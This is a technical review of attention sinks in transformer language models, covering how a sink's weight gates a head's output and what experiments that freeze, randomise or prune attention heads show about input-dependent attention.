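A head that writes a constant output while it attends to its sink can still respond to the text when its attention moves to other tokens. Its response depends on how much attention weight leaves the sink and which tokens receive it.

### The sink's weight as a gate

Take one attending token. Let $z_j$ be the score it gives to position $j$, and let $a_s$ be the attention weight it gives to the sink. The head output splits into two parts:

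$$o = a_s v_s + (1-a_s)\,m, \qquad m = \sum_{j\ne s}\frac{A_j}{1-a_s}\,v_j .$$

The vector $m$ is the average value vector of the other positions, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. It is what the head would write if there were no sink. The factor $1-a_s$ sets how much of it reaches the output, and the softmax gives this factor a simple form:

$$1-a_s = \frac{\sum_{j\ne s} e^{z_j}}{e^{z_s}+\sum_{j\ne s} e^{z_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(L-z_s)}} = \sigma(L-z_s), \qquad L=\log\sum_{j\ne s}e^{z_j}.$$

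Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. $L$ is the log-sum-exp of the other scores. With $n$ other tokens, $L$ lies between the highest of their scores and that score plus $\log n$.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity and calls $1-a_s$ an implicit gate, because it scales the rest of the output as a learned multiplier between 0 and 1 would. The sink's score acts as a threshold. When $L$ is well below it, the gate is almost closed and the head writes roughly $v_s$. When $L$ is well above it, the gate is almost open and the head writes roughly $m$. If a head has several sinks, the gate is one minus their combined weight, and the threshold is the log-sum-exp of their scores.

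Fu and colleagues assume that the sink's value vector is close to zero, so that a head outputs almost nothing when its gate is closed. They tested this in Qwen3-8B by setting the first token's value vector to zero after the model had cached it. Doing so only in heads that gave the first token more than 75 per cent of their weight on average barely changed the mean score on nine benchmarks, from 70.36 to 70.38. Doing so in every head lowered the mean to 64.10 and accuracy on MMLU from 75.4 to 50.3 per cent. They call the overall loss negligible, which is hard to accept for a model that lost a third of its MMLU accuracy, although the larger Qwen3-14B lost only about one point on average. The assumption therefore looks safe for heads with strong sinks but not for heads in general. The identity holds without it, as long as we keep the term $a_s v_s$.

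### One strong match

In the earlier example, a sink's score was 12 above those of 1,000 other tokens. Here the sink scores 12, one of the other tokens (the match) scores above zero, and the remaining 999 score zero.

| Score of the match | $L$ | Gate, $1-a_s$ | Weight on the match | Weight on the match if there were no sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no match) | 6.9 | 0.6% | under 0.001% | 0.1% |
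| 7 | 7.6 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 52% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 12% | 12% | 96% |
| 12 | 12.0 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 14 | 14.0 | 88% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 17 | 17.0 | 99.3% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The output is almost exactly the sink's value vector when no token matches, and almost exactly the match's value vector when a match scores 17. Most of the change happens between scores of 10 and 14. A token needs a score of about 12 to get half the weight, compared with about 7 without the sink, so the sink's main effect is to suppress weak matches.

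The gate can also open without any clear match. If all 1,000 tokens scored 6, $L$ would be 12.9 and the gate would be 71 per cent open, but the head would write an average over the whole text. A much longer text also opens the gate, because more tokens add to $L$. Based on earlier work on softmax by Veličković and colleagues, Barbero and colleagues expect switches of this kind to eventually become less sharp as texts grow longer.

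The attending token's query affects both the sink's score, which sets the threshold, and the scores for the other tokens. In trained models, however, the threshold may hardly vary. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) added 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the end of a short text and recorded the scores in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, an openly released language model. Scores for the two sinks, the first token and the first full stop, varied much less than scores for the other tokens. For attending tokens like the 128 tested, then, whether the gate opens depends mainly on the other scores. The exceptions would be tokens that a head treats as special, which a random sample could easily miss.

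### A head that detects apostrophes

The apostrophe head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends to the start token unless the preceding token is an apostrophe. In "I've", for example, the token "ve" attends sharply to the apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues compare the head to an "if-else" statement.

The start token has the shortest value vector in the text and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head changes the residual stream very little by default and a lot when the condition holds.

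The head's output is also nearly fixed when its gate is open. Gemma 7B uses token positions only in the queries and keys, so an apostrophe has the same first-layer value vector in every text. The head's output is therefore always close to one of two constant vectors. The input only determines which of the two the head writes, and this gives later layers little information beyond whether the preceding token was an apostrophe.

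### A toy model with two kinds of token

Guo and colleagues built an artificial task, Bigram-Backcopy, that requires a head to switch. Each text is a string drawn from a vocabulary of 64 characters and begins with a start token. After most characters, the next one is random, with the same probabilities for each pair as in a sample of Shakespeare. But "t", "e" and the space are triggers, and the character after a trigger is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "at" is followed by "a". The model has one attention head and one MLP.

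After training, ordinary characters attended to the start token, whose value vector was the shortest, and triggers attended to the character before them. Setting the attention output to zero did not affect predictions after ordinary characters, but it made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing. Setting the MLP's output to zero made predictions after ordinary characters almost random, but those after triggers stayed much better than random.

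Guo and colleagues call a head active on a token if it adds a lot to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds little, so one head can alternate between the two within a text. Fesser and colleagues found something similar in their no-op task, where the weights reported earlier mean that the gate was 0.7 per cent open for tokens that needed no update and 98.8 per cent open for the rest. The trigger task in Ran-Milo's necessity theorem has the same structure.

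Barbero and colleagues describe the apostrophe head as a real-world example of Bigram-Backcopy. Both have a default state and an exception. In the Bigram-Backcopy toy task, the attending token triggers the exception, and the head copies whatever character precedes that token, so its output can take many values when it is active. The apostrophe head instead responds to the token it attends to, and it always writes roughly the same vector when it does.

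The toy task also suggests why gates close so tightly. In a simplified version of the model, an ordinary character gives the start token a score of $\alpha$ and gives each of $M$ other tokens a score of zero. The gate is then $M/(e^{\alpha}+M)$. The MLP already predicts the next character, so anything that leaks through the gate only makes the prediction worse. Guo and colleagues prove that if the start token's value vector stays fixed, with all its entries equal, the score grows with training time $t$ as

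$$\alpha(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + r(t),$$

where $r(t)$ stays bounded. Once $\alpha$ is large, the leak is about $Me^{-\alpha}$, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Halving it takes about four times as much training. In the trained toy model, the errors on both kinds of character were close to zero within 1,000 steps, yet the start token's score and weight went on growing long afterwards.

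Their second result concerns what the head writes while its gate is nearly closed. In the simplified model, the head output adds directly to the scores of the 64 possible next characters. A character $k$ that occurs $M_k$ times leaks an amount proportional to $M_k\xi_k$ into its own score, where $\xi_k$ is the length of its value vector. If $\alpha$ stays fixed, the start token's value vector converges to $\beta_k = c - e^{-\alpha}M_k\xi_k$, where $c$ is a constant. The head then adds

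$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta_k + M_k\xi_k}{e^{\alpha}+M} = \frac{c\,e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}$$

to the score of every character. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the sink's value vector exactly cancels the leak. This works only because the analysis treats the counts $M_k$ as the same in every text. In real text they vary, and a constant vector could cancel only the average leak. Guo and colleagues also point out that this balance is possible at any value of $\alpha$, so it does not prove that a strong sink must form, although their trained models did develop large scores.

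OLMo-7B followed a similar course during training. In layer 24, on a short test text, the average weight on the two sinks rose quickly and then settled between 0.9 and 1. Between 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, the sink's score relative to the others grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while the sinks' value vectors shrank.

### Active on code, dormant on prose

Guo and colleagues then looked for heads in Llama-2-7B that switch between types of text. Their clearest example is head 25 in layer 16, which attends to a sink on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on code from GitHub. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's loss rose significantly on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia text. They plot these changes without stating their size, so the experiment is better evidence of the contrast than of the head's importance.

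This head would have seemed removable if it had been tested only on Wikipedia text. The result also helps explain why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove so many heads by choosing them separately for each input.

The type of text only roughly describes what opens the gate. The gate has a separate value for each token, so something in code must raise other tokens' scores or lower the sink's, and the experiment doesn't identify what. Two other heads in the same layer were harder to interpret. Head 28 is more active on Wikipedia text than on code, while head 20 is active on some inputs and dormant on others, with no visible difference between Wikipedia and code. Guo and colleagues state that many heads depend on context in this way, but they show three of the model's 1,024.

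### Heads as experts

Fu and colleagues compare an attention layer to a mixture of experts, a layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each one contributes to each token. In their reading, the heads are the experts and the gates $1-a_s$ are the router.

The comparison fits in that each head has its own gate, which varies from token to token. But routers usually make experts compete, so choosing one excludes others, whereas every gate in an attention layer could be open at once. A router is also separate from its experts, while a head's gate depends on the same scores that determine $m$. When a head has a strong match, its gate can therefore stay closed only if the sink's score rises too.

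*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) provides some evidence that a gate's dependence on the input matters. In its experiments, adding a gate to each head or channel removed the need for sinks when the gate varied with the current token's vector, but not when its setting was fixed. If sinks only shrank each head's output by a constant factor, a fixed gate should have been able to replace them.

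Mixtures of experts often collapse, meaning the router mostly uses a few experts. To look for the same problem among heads, Fu and colleagues define a head's importance as its average gate over all tokens. Across language models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, a few heads in each layer had high averages and many had very low ones. The imbalance was greater in larger models. In models they trained themselves, it grew during training and then levelled off, and the same heads had high averages on different datasets.

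They then added a term to the training loss that penalises differences in average gate between the heads of a layer. In models with ordinary attention, this raised the mean benchmark score by 1.3 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.8 at 1 billion and 1.4 at 2 billion. When they applied the same penalty to an existing model, Qwen3-8B, the open gates stayed open and nearly all the others opened to match. They therefore exempted the most active heads from the penalty. In all three models they tried, fine-tuning with this version gave average scores on reasoning tasks 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

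These gains suggest that training can leave some heads underused. But the averages don't show that a head with a low score contributes little. Fu and colleagues compared model families on 500 school mathematics questions from GSM8K. A head that is active only on code, like head 25 in Llama-2-7B, could look collapsed on those questions.

### Why averages mislead

Even on the right kind of text, the average gate doesn't show whether a head's gate is always slightly open or occasionally wide open. In the worked example above, the gate was 0.6 per cent open without a match and 99.3 per cent open with a strong one. If a strong match occurs at one position in a hundred, the average gate is 1.6 per cent. A head whose gate is 1.6 per cent open at every position has the same average, but it never writes much more than its sink's value vector.

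The deviation share has a similar weakness. Suppose a head writes a constant vector $b$ at 99 per cent of positions and $b+w$ at the other 1 per cent, where $w$ is as long as $b$ and perpendicular to it. If both have length one, the average output is $b+0.01w$, and

$$D = \frac{0.99\times 0.01^2 + 0.01\times 0.99^2}{0.99\times 1 + 0.01\times 2} = \frac{0.0099}{1.01} \approx 0.0098 .$$

The output responds to its input at the rare positions, although the share of about 1 per cent makes it seem nearly fixed. Those positions account for 99 per cent of the squared deviation, and $w$ is the only part of the output that depends on the input. Replacing the output with its average would barely change the common positions but would remove 99 per cent of $w$ from the rare ones.

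For a general frequency $p$ and general lengths, the share is

$$D = \frac{p(1-p)\,\|w\|^2}{\|b\|^2+p\,\|w\|^2} .$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, the share rises to 0.08 if $w$ is three times as long as $b$, and to about 0.5 if $w$ is ten times as long. If $b$ is zero, so that the head is a no-op by default, the share is 0.99. All of these heads respond to the same event equally often, and a later layer could detect the event from any of their outputs.

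Averaging the model's loss can also hide a rare response. The loss at a position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Suppose that removing $w$ raises the loss by 2 at each of the rare positions, making the correct token about seven times less likely there. The average loss over the whole text rises by only 0.02, which raises a perplexity of 7 to 7.14. A researcher might reasonably call that negligible. If the event is equally likely at every position, there is also a 37 per cent chance that it never occurs in a text of 100 tokens.

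An arithmetic experiment shows how much can depend on a head's output at specific positions. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave the language model Gemma-2 9B prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where each example answer is one more than the true sum. With 16 examples, the model followed this pattern in 86 per cent of cases. Ye and colleagues had identified six heads that attend from the final equals sign to the answers in the earlier examples. They replaced the outputs of these heads with those from the same heads on a matching prompt with correct sums.

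The model then gave the ordinary sum every time instead of the shifted answer. The same replacement in six randomly chosen heads had little effect. The replacement preserved whatever the six heads write in the same way for both prompts, so the change in the answer came entirely from the part that varied. The experiment shows that the variable part of a few heads' outputs can completely determine a model's answer. It does not show how often a rare departure from a sink has such an effect, because Ye and colleagues did not select these heads for having a sink.

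### What "nearly fixed" means for a switch

A head that works as a switch has two states, and we can measure how much its output varies in each. Let $p$ be the share of positions at which the gate is open. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_o$ be the average outputs with the gate closed and open, and let $V_c$ and $V_o$ be the mean squared deviations from those averages. If we treat every position as either closed or open, the total deviation is

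$$\mathbb{E}\,\|o-\bar o\|^2 = (1-p)\,V_c + p\,V_o + p(1-p)\,\|\mu_o-\mu_c\|^2 .$$

The first term is small if the sink contribution is constant and little leaks through the gate. The second measures how much the head's message varies when it writes one, and the third reflects the difference between writing a message and not writing one. Only the third term should be large in the apostrophe head, but the second is also large in the Bigram-Backcopy head because that head copies many different characters.

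The sink makes only $V_c$ small. If the total is also small relative to the output's length, the reason may be that the gate seldom opens, in which case the result depends on which texts the researcher chose. "Input-dependent but nearly fixed" accurately describes such a head if it means that the output is almost constant until a particular condition holds. A constant vector could replace the head on any text where the condition never occurs, as it apparently could for head 25 on Wikipedia text. Where the condition occurs, the constant would remove the response that distinguishes the head from a bias term.

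## How much of a model's attention can be fixed in advance or removed?

Researchers have fixed every attention pattern in a model, or removed an eighth of its heads, and reported modest drops in performance. To interpret these drops as evidence about the input-dependent part of attention, we need to know what each experiment held fixed and whether the rest of the model could adjust afterwards.

Fixing a head's attention pattern does not fix its output, because the value vectors still depend on the input text. Fixing the pattern removes the part of the output's deviation that comes from unusual weights, but not the part that comes from unusual values.

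### Average patterns in pretrained encoders

Hassid and colleagues' method, PAPA, replaced each head's attention patterns in BERT-style models with that head's average pattern, which lowered the score by about 8 per cent across six tasks. Whether 8 per cent is small depends on how much the heads contributed in the first place. For one model, RoBERTa-base, they also tried setting every head's output to zero, and making every token attend only to itself.

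| RoBERTa-base | Grammaticality (CoLA) | Paraphrase (MRPC) | Sentiment (SST-2) | Entailment (MNLI) | Named entities | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Average patterns | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Attention to self only | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Zero output | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

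With no attention output, the model still scores 0.80 on the paraphrase test, so the heads add only 0.05 there, and the fixed patterns keep 0.02 of that. On named entities, the heads add 0.35 and the fixed patterns keep 0.32. Averaged over the six tasks, the fixed patterns keep roughly 60 per cent of what the heads add, though this figure is imprecise because the scores have only two decimals. The fixed patterns look worse by this measure than by the model's average relative drop, which is just under 10 per cent.

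Entailment loses the most by this measure, with fixed patterns keeping only a quarter of the heads' contribution. That would make sense if the task requires matching words between two sentences, because the positions of those words vary. Recognising a name often requires only the neighbouring words, and about 90 per cent of the average patterns put much of their weight on the token itself or its neighbours. Hassid and colleagues state that no model lost more than 20 per cent, but RoBERTa-base lost a third of its score on the grammaticality test, so their statement holds there only if "20 per cent" means 20 points on the scale.

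They also replaced only some of the patterns. For each head, they trained a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that mixed the live pattern $A$ with the average pattern $C$:

$$B = \lambda A + (1-\lambda)\,C .$$

They then fixed the attention patterns of the heads with the smallest $\lambda$. In almost all cases, they could fix half the patterns without a major loss in performance, and a few models improved slightly. But they learned $\lambda$ together with the classifier for a task, so the heads whose attention still varied with the input were the ones that task needed, and another task might need different ones.

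### Random patterns in models trained from scratch

PAPA leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains only a classifier on top. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) instead trained Llama-type models with part of the attention mechanism frozen at its random starting values. Two of their similar-sounding variants test different things.

In Frozen-QK, the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keep their random starting values. The head still computes its scores from the current text, as $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$ divided by the usual constant, so its pattern varies with the input. Training can still shape that pattern indirectly by changing the vectors $x_i$ that enter the layer. In the other variant, MixiT, the pattern is a random matrix, drawn once and used for every text. Its weights for each token sum to one but can be negative.

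The table gives percentage accuracy for the tasks and perplexity for the two bodies of text. Dong and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, which is converted here assuming it is the natural logarithm.

| | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, up to 30 pairs | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Chained retrieval | 99.99 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
| Addition of ten-digit numbers | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
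| Balanced parentheses | 95.8 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6 | 90.9 | 92.6 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| Perplexity on educational web text | 21.1 | 23.6 | 59.1 |

In the retrieval task, the model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must return the matching value. A head whose attention pattern depends on the input can attend to the matching pair. With a fixed pattern, the last token's attention weights are the same whichever key it holds, so the model has to combine all the pairs into one vector and use the MLPs to extract the right value. MixiT's accuracy falls quickly as the number of pairs grows. Addition doesn't have this problem because each digit is always in the same position.

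Frozen-QK's perplexity is a third higher than the standard model's on Wikipedia text and 12 per cent higher on the educational text. Dong and colleagues call it competitive in language modelling, but the gap on Wikipedia text is large. Frozen-QK is evidence that query and key matrices need little training, but it doesn't test fixed attention patterns. MixiT does fix the patterns, and its perplexity is 2.6 to 2.8 times the standard model's.

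However, MixiT is a harsh test because it fixes every head at once and uses random patterns rather than averages of useful ones. A model might perform much better with fixed patterns if most of its heads still computed attention from the input and the fixed ones kept the patterns they had learned.

### Freezing the steadiest heads during training

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method they call Selective Attention Freezing. They trained a language model normally for the first half of training, froze the attention patterns of the heads that varied least, and then finished training the rest of the model, including the frozen heads' value and output matrices.

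To choose the heads, Li and colleagues run the half-trained model on $N$ sample texts of length $T$. In the main experiment these are 32 texts of 4,096 tokens. For each head they compute the average pattern $\hat A$ and the score

$$s = \frac{1}{(N-1)\,T^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|A^{(n)}-\hat A\big\|_F^2 ,$$

where $A^{(n)}$ is the head's pattern on text $n$ and the double bars with the subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A low score means that the head's weights barely differ from one text to the next. They freeze the heads with the lowest scores and give each one its average pattern. For any fixed pattern $P$, the expected squared error is

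$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A-P\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|A-\bar A\|_F^2 + \|P-\bar A\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\bar A$ is the true average. The average is therefore the best fixed pattern by this measure, and the score estimates the error that remains even with the best choice. This concerns the attention weights alone. A small error in the weights could still change the output a lot if the value vectors are long.

Storing a full pattern for 4,096 tokens takes over eight million numbers per head, so they approximate it with two lists:

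$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha_j+\rho_{i-j}\big)}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp\big(\alpha_k+\rho_{i-k}\big)} .$$

The list $\alpha$ holds a preference for each position in the text, so it could represent a sink at the first token. The list $\rho$ holds a preference for each distance between two tokens. The approximation changed final perplexity by less than 0.014 per cent.

Their smaller model has 124 million parameters and 144 heads. Freezing 25 per cent of the heads raised its perplexity from 23.86 to 24.05, an increase of 0.77 per cent on average over three training runs. In a single run of a billion-parameter model on texts of 8,192 tokens, the increase was 0.51 per cent.

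Perplexity rises faster than the number of frozen heads. Freezing half of the heads raised it by 2.49 per cent in the smaller model and 2.03 per cent in the larger one. The second quarter of the heads therefore added more than twice as much perplexity as the first in the smaller model, and three times as much in the larger. This is to be expected if the score ranks heads sensibly, and it means that the figure for 25 per cent can't be extrapolated to a whole model. The computational saving is also modest, with training steps running 1.06 to 1.07 times as fast when 25 per cent of the heads are frozen.

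### How much retraining hides

Freezing heads raises perplexity only slightly if training continues afterwards. When Li and colleagues froze a quarter of the heads at points between 25 and 60 per cent of the way through training, final perplexity rose by 0.66 to 0.72 per cent. It rose by 0.94 per cent when they froze the heads at 75 per cent, and by 8.17 per cent when they froze them after training had finished.

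In one run, perplexity on a small set of texts rose by about 5.1 per cent as soon as they froze the heads at the midpoint of training. By the end of training, the gap on the main test set was 0.67 per cent. The model had recovered from most of the initial damage, either because other components had taken over the lost function or because the model had learned to use the fixed patterns. Freezing a set of heads chosen to disturb the residual stream as little as possible did less damage at first, 4.1 per cent, but left a larger gap at the end, 0.79 per cent. The immediate damage was therefore a poor predictor of the damage that remained after training.

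The contents of the fixed patterns also mattered little. Li and colleagues tried five kinds, including one with random values for $\alpha$ and $\rho$. In a single run for each, with a quarter of the heads frozen at the midpoint, perplexity rose by between 0.66 and 0.78 per cent. The average pattern did better than the random one for every fraction of heads and freezing time they tested, but with a quarter frozen the margin was about a tenth of a percentage point. This suggests that the model didn't depend on the details of what these heads had learned to attend to. Letting the fitted patterns continue to learn lowered perplexity by only another 0.01 per cent.

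The experiment is thus evidence of what a model can learn to do without when it has half its training to adjust. The 8.17 per cent rise without retraining better indicates how much the finished model was using the variation in these heads' weights, although part of it may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues also froze heads in Qwen3-4B, a finished model, without training it further. When they froze 10 per cent of the heads, accuracy on five tasks fell by an average of 0.37 points, and it fell further when they froze more.

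### Steady heads are mostly diffuse heads

In the 124-million-parameter models, the steadiest heads spread their attention widely rather than concentrating it on a sink. Li and colleagues compared the 36 chosen heads with the others, which they weighted to match the chosen heads' distribution over the layers. Entropy, which is higher when attention is more even, averaged 0.84 for the chosen heads and 0.68 for the others, on a scale where perfectly even attention scores one. The chosen heads gave 19 per cent of their weight to the 64 most recent tokens, against 41 per cent for the others. Most of the chosen heads were in the first four of the model's twelve layers.

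On average, the first token received 0.023 per cent of the chosen heads' attention weight, compared with about 0.034 per cent if attention had been perfectly even at the positions measured. Because that average covers 36 heads, no single head could have given the first token more than about 0.8 per cent on average, so none had a strong sink there. The study therefore provides little evidence about how constant a sink head's output is.

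The way the score counts variation partly explains why it favours diffuse heads. For one row of weights $a$ with average $\bar a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\bar a\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|a\|^2-\|\bar a\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}\,\|a\|^2 .$$

If a head spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens, $\|a\|^2$ is 0.001, so its variation can't exceed 0.001 even if those tokens are different in every text. If a head puts all its weight on one token, and that token is different in every text, its variation is close to 1. Low variation can therefore mean that a head's weights are the same for every text, or only that each weight is small.

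A head that always gave a sink 99 per cent of its weight would also score very low. None of the chosen heads did this, which suggests either that these small models had few steady sinks at the first token or that the weights on those sinks varied too much from text to text. Diffuse attention only partly explains why the score works. When Li and colleagues froze heads one at a time, freezing those with lower scores did less damage, even among heads with similar entropy in the same layer (partial rank correlation 0.54). Freezing the same number of random heads in each layer did nearly twice as much damage as freezing the chosen ones.

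### Freezing compared with removal

A head whose pattern can be fixed might still write something the model needs, so Li and colleagues compared freezing heads with removing them. They also tried a different way of choosing which heads to remove. They multiplied each head's output by a number that starts at one, measured how strongly the loss responded to a tiny change in that number, and removed the heads for which the loss barely responded.

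In the table, "midpoint" means the heads were changed halfway through the normal training run. "Later" means they were changed after the full run, and the model was then trained for another half of that run's length. Each group's rise in perplexity is relative to an unchanged model with the same further training. A quarter of the heads were changed in every case.

| Treatment | Midpoint, same amount of text | Midpoint, same training time | Later, same amount of text |
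|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the steadiest heads | 0.66% | 0.46% | 1.6% |
| Remove the steadiest heads | 0.81% | 0.11% | 2.0% |
| Freeze random heads | 1.28% | 1.24% | – |
| Remove the heads with least effect on the loss | – | – | 1.3% |

Freezing the steadiest heads did better than removing the same heads when both models saw the same amount of text. With equal training time, removal did better, because a model with fewer heads trains faster and so sees more text. After the later change, removing the heads with the least effect on the loss harmed performance less than freezing the steadiest ones. In the smaller model, low variance did not identify the best heads to remove. The two methods agreed on only 19 to 21 of the 36 heads. In the billion-parameter model, freezing did slightly better, with a perplexity of 12.51 compared with 12.53 for removal, but this small difference comes from one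 run.

Freezing the steadiest heads at the midpoint differed from removing them by only 0.14 percentage points, so after retraining, perplexity depended little on whether these heads wrote anything. Their output mattered much more in an associative recall test. Li and colleagues briefly trained the later models to look up values in lists of eight key–value pairs, then tested them on longer lists. With 64 pairs, the model with frozen heads got 54 per cent right, compared with 26 per cent for the unchanged model and 27 and 29 per cent for the two models with heads removed.

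This result calls for caution because the frozen model's accuracy varied a good deal between training runs, and the advantage was much smaller for models with heads frozen at the midpoint. Freezing heads in a model that had already learned the task gave no consistent benefit. On longer texts with only eight pairs, removal did slightly better. Still, freezing kept value vectors that depend on the input, while removal did not, and a task outside ordinary next-word prediction showed a difference that barely appeared in perplexity.

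### Heads that write little on a particular input

Removing a head without retraining asks more directly whether a finished model is using it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do this afresh for every input, and the share of heads they can set to zero depends on how they decide which heads are inactive. They tried six measures:

- the average weight on the first token
- the average entropy of the weights
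- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all the value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens

Dividing each measure by its average over the layer gave six more measures. For every measure, they varied the threshold to select up to 30 per cent of the heads, set those heads to zero, and recorded accuracy on MMLU.

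When heads were chosen by first-token weight, only 4.6 per cent on average could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. The 12 per cent mentioned earlier comes from using the best of the other measures for each model. This favours the higher figure somewhat, because the best of eleven measures was picked after seeing the results. But one measure, the average output length relative to the layer, was the best by itself in eight of the fourteen models.

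Unlike attention weights, output length also depends on the value vectors. First-token weight also misses sinks at other positions. OLMo-2 often uses a second sink later in the text, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. The two measures differed most in a version of OLMo-2 trained on preference data, where first-token weight allowed 2.1 per cent of heads to be removed and relative output length allowed 20.6 per cent. In Qwen2.5-14B, which uses the first token, first-token weight allowed slightly more heads to be removed than relative output length did, at 11.0 against 9.9 per cent.

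First-token weight was also a less stable criterion across datasets than relative output length. Selecting 15 per cent of the heads in the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2 required a first-token weight threshold of 0.08 on MMLU and 0.27 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A head that gives the first token 8 per cent of its weight hardly has a sink there. The corresponding thresholds for relative output length were 0.46 and 0.44.

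Under those last thresholds, a head could count as "inactive" even when its output's length was over 40 per cent of the layer's average. The test shows only that the model could still answer without that head. MMLU makes this easier, since the score depends on the probabilities of four answers at a single position. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test generation, where wrongly removing one head could spoil everything that follows. On two other multiple-choice tests, the removable share was higher, at 14 and 21 per cent. The share therefore depends on the task as well as the model, as one would expect if some heads are active only on certain kinds of text.

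### Removing sink heads for good

Compressing a model by removing heads means removing the same heads for every input. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the heads that give the first token the most attention weight on MMLU questions, by setting their part of the output matrix to zero. It keeps all heads in the first and last layers and does not retrain the model.

Removing one such head at a time barely changed MMLU accuracy in any of three models. The effect of removing heads with little weight on the first token was less predictable, and removing some of them lowered accuracy. But a model may tolerate losing one head because another does the same job, so removing many together is a harder test.

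At a pruning ratio of 12.5 per cent, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 64.8 to 64.1 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9 to 64.3 per cent in Qwen3-4B. The heads look redundant on these tests, but the same ratio lowered scores more when the models had to write out an answer. The table gives scores in per cent before and after pruning.

| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
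|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 | 60.5 → 58.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.5 → 66.7 | 42.7 → 40.2 | 74.7 → 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 70.4 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 | 44.2 → 37.6 |

Qwen3-4B lost almost two thirds of its mathematics score, although its multiple-choice average hardly changed. One possibility is that small errors add up in a written solution. If pruning added a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each of 100 tokens, about 37 per cent of the correct solutions would stay correct, which happens to match the share that Qwen3-4B kept. Another possibility is that the heads respond to something that occurs in worked solutions but rarely in multiple-choice questions. These results can't separate the two explanations, but either would make the multiple-choice average a bad test of whether the heads are needed.

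In another model, Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity showed the damage earlier than multiple-choice scores did. At a pruning ratio of 25 per cent, the multiple-choice average fell from 67.3 to 63.1 per cent, while perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55, which means the correct next token was typically about 2.7 times less likely. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* concludes that perplexity is a limited guide to useful ability. There is some support for this, since a rival pruning method gave Llama a lower perplexity but worse multiple-choice scores. Even so, a rise this large means that the removed heads were helping the model predict ordinary text.

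A sink head's contribution need not vary with the input. Setting the head to zero removes its constant contribution along with any response to the text, and the experiments on the sink contribution showed that removing the constant part alone harms some models. Li and colleagues report that FLAP, an older pruning method, compensates for the features it removes by adding a constant bias in their place. Repeating the sink-head experiment with each head's average output instead of zero would show how much of the damage comes from losing the constant part.

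### "Inert" heads in BLOOM

Attention weight alone is a weak basis for calling a head useless. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) relies on it to diagnose heads in BLOOM, a family of openly released language models. A head is classed as collapsed if it gives the first position more than half its weight on average, and as functionally inert if it gives more than 95 per cent. Of the 384 heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 136 fall in the collapsed range and three in the inert range. Across four sizes of BLOOM, 31 to 44 per cent of heads are affected.

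Schallon argues that collapsed heads write almost nothing because the first token's value vector carries little meaning. But a value vector can be long even if it carries no meaning, and the diagnosis measures only attention weights, not the lengths of value vectors or outputs. As earlier examples showed, a head that gives a sink most of its weight can still respond to the rest of the text or write a substantial constant.

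The study's repair procedure provides a partial test. Schallon gave selected heads new random query, key and value matrices, set their output matrices to zero to avoid disrupting the model, and then trained only those heads. Until that training began, the selected heads wrote nothing, so the model was in effect running without them. In one experiment, 126 heads were reset this way, of which 112 were collapsed by the study's definition. Perplexity on the training texts rose from 16.99 to 19.25, or about 13 per cent. This is a mild rise for the loss of a third of the model's heads, and the 14 healthy heads may account for some of it, but it does not support treating the whole group as inert.

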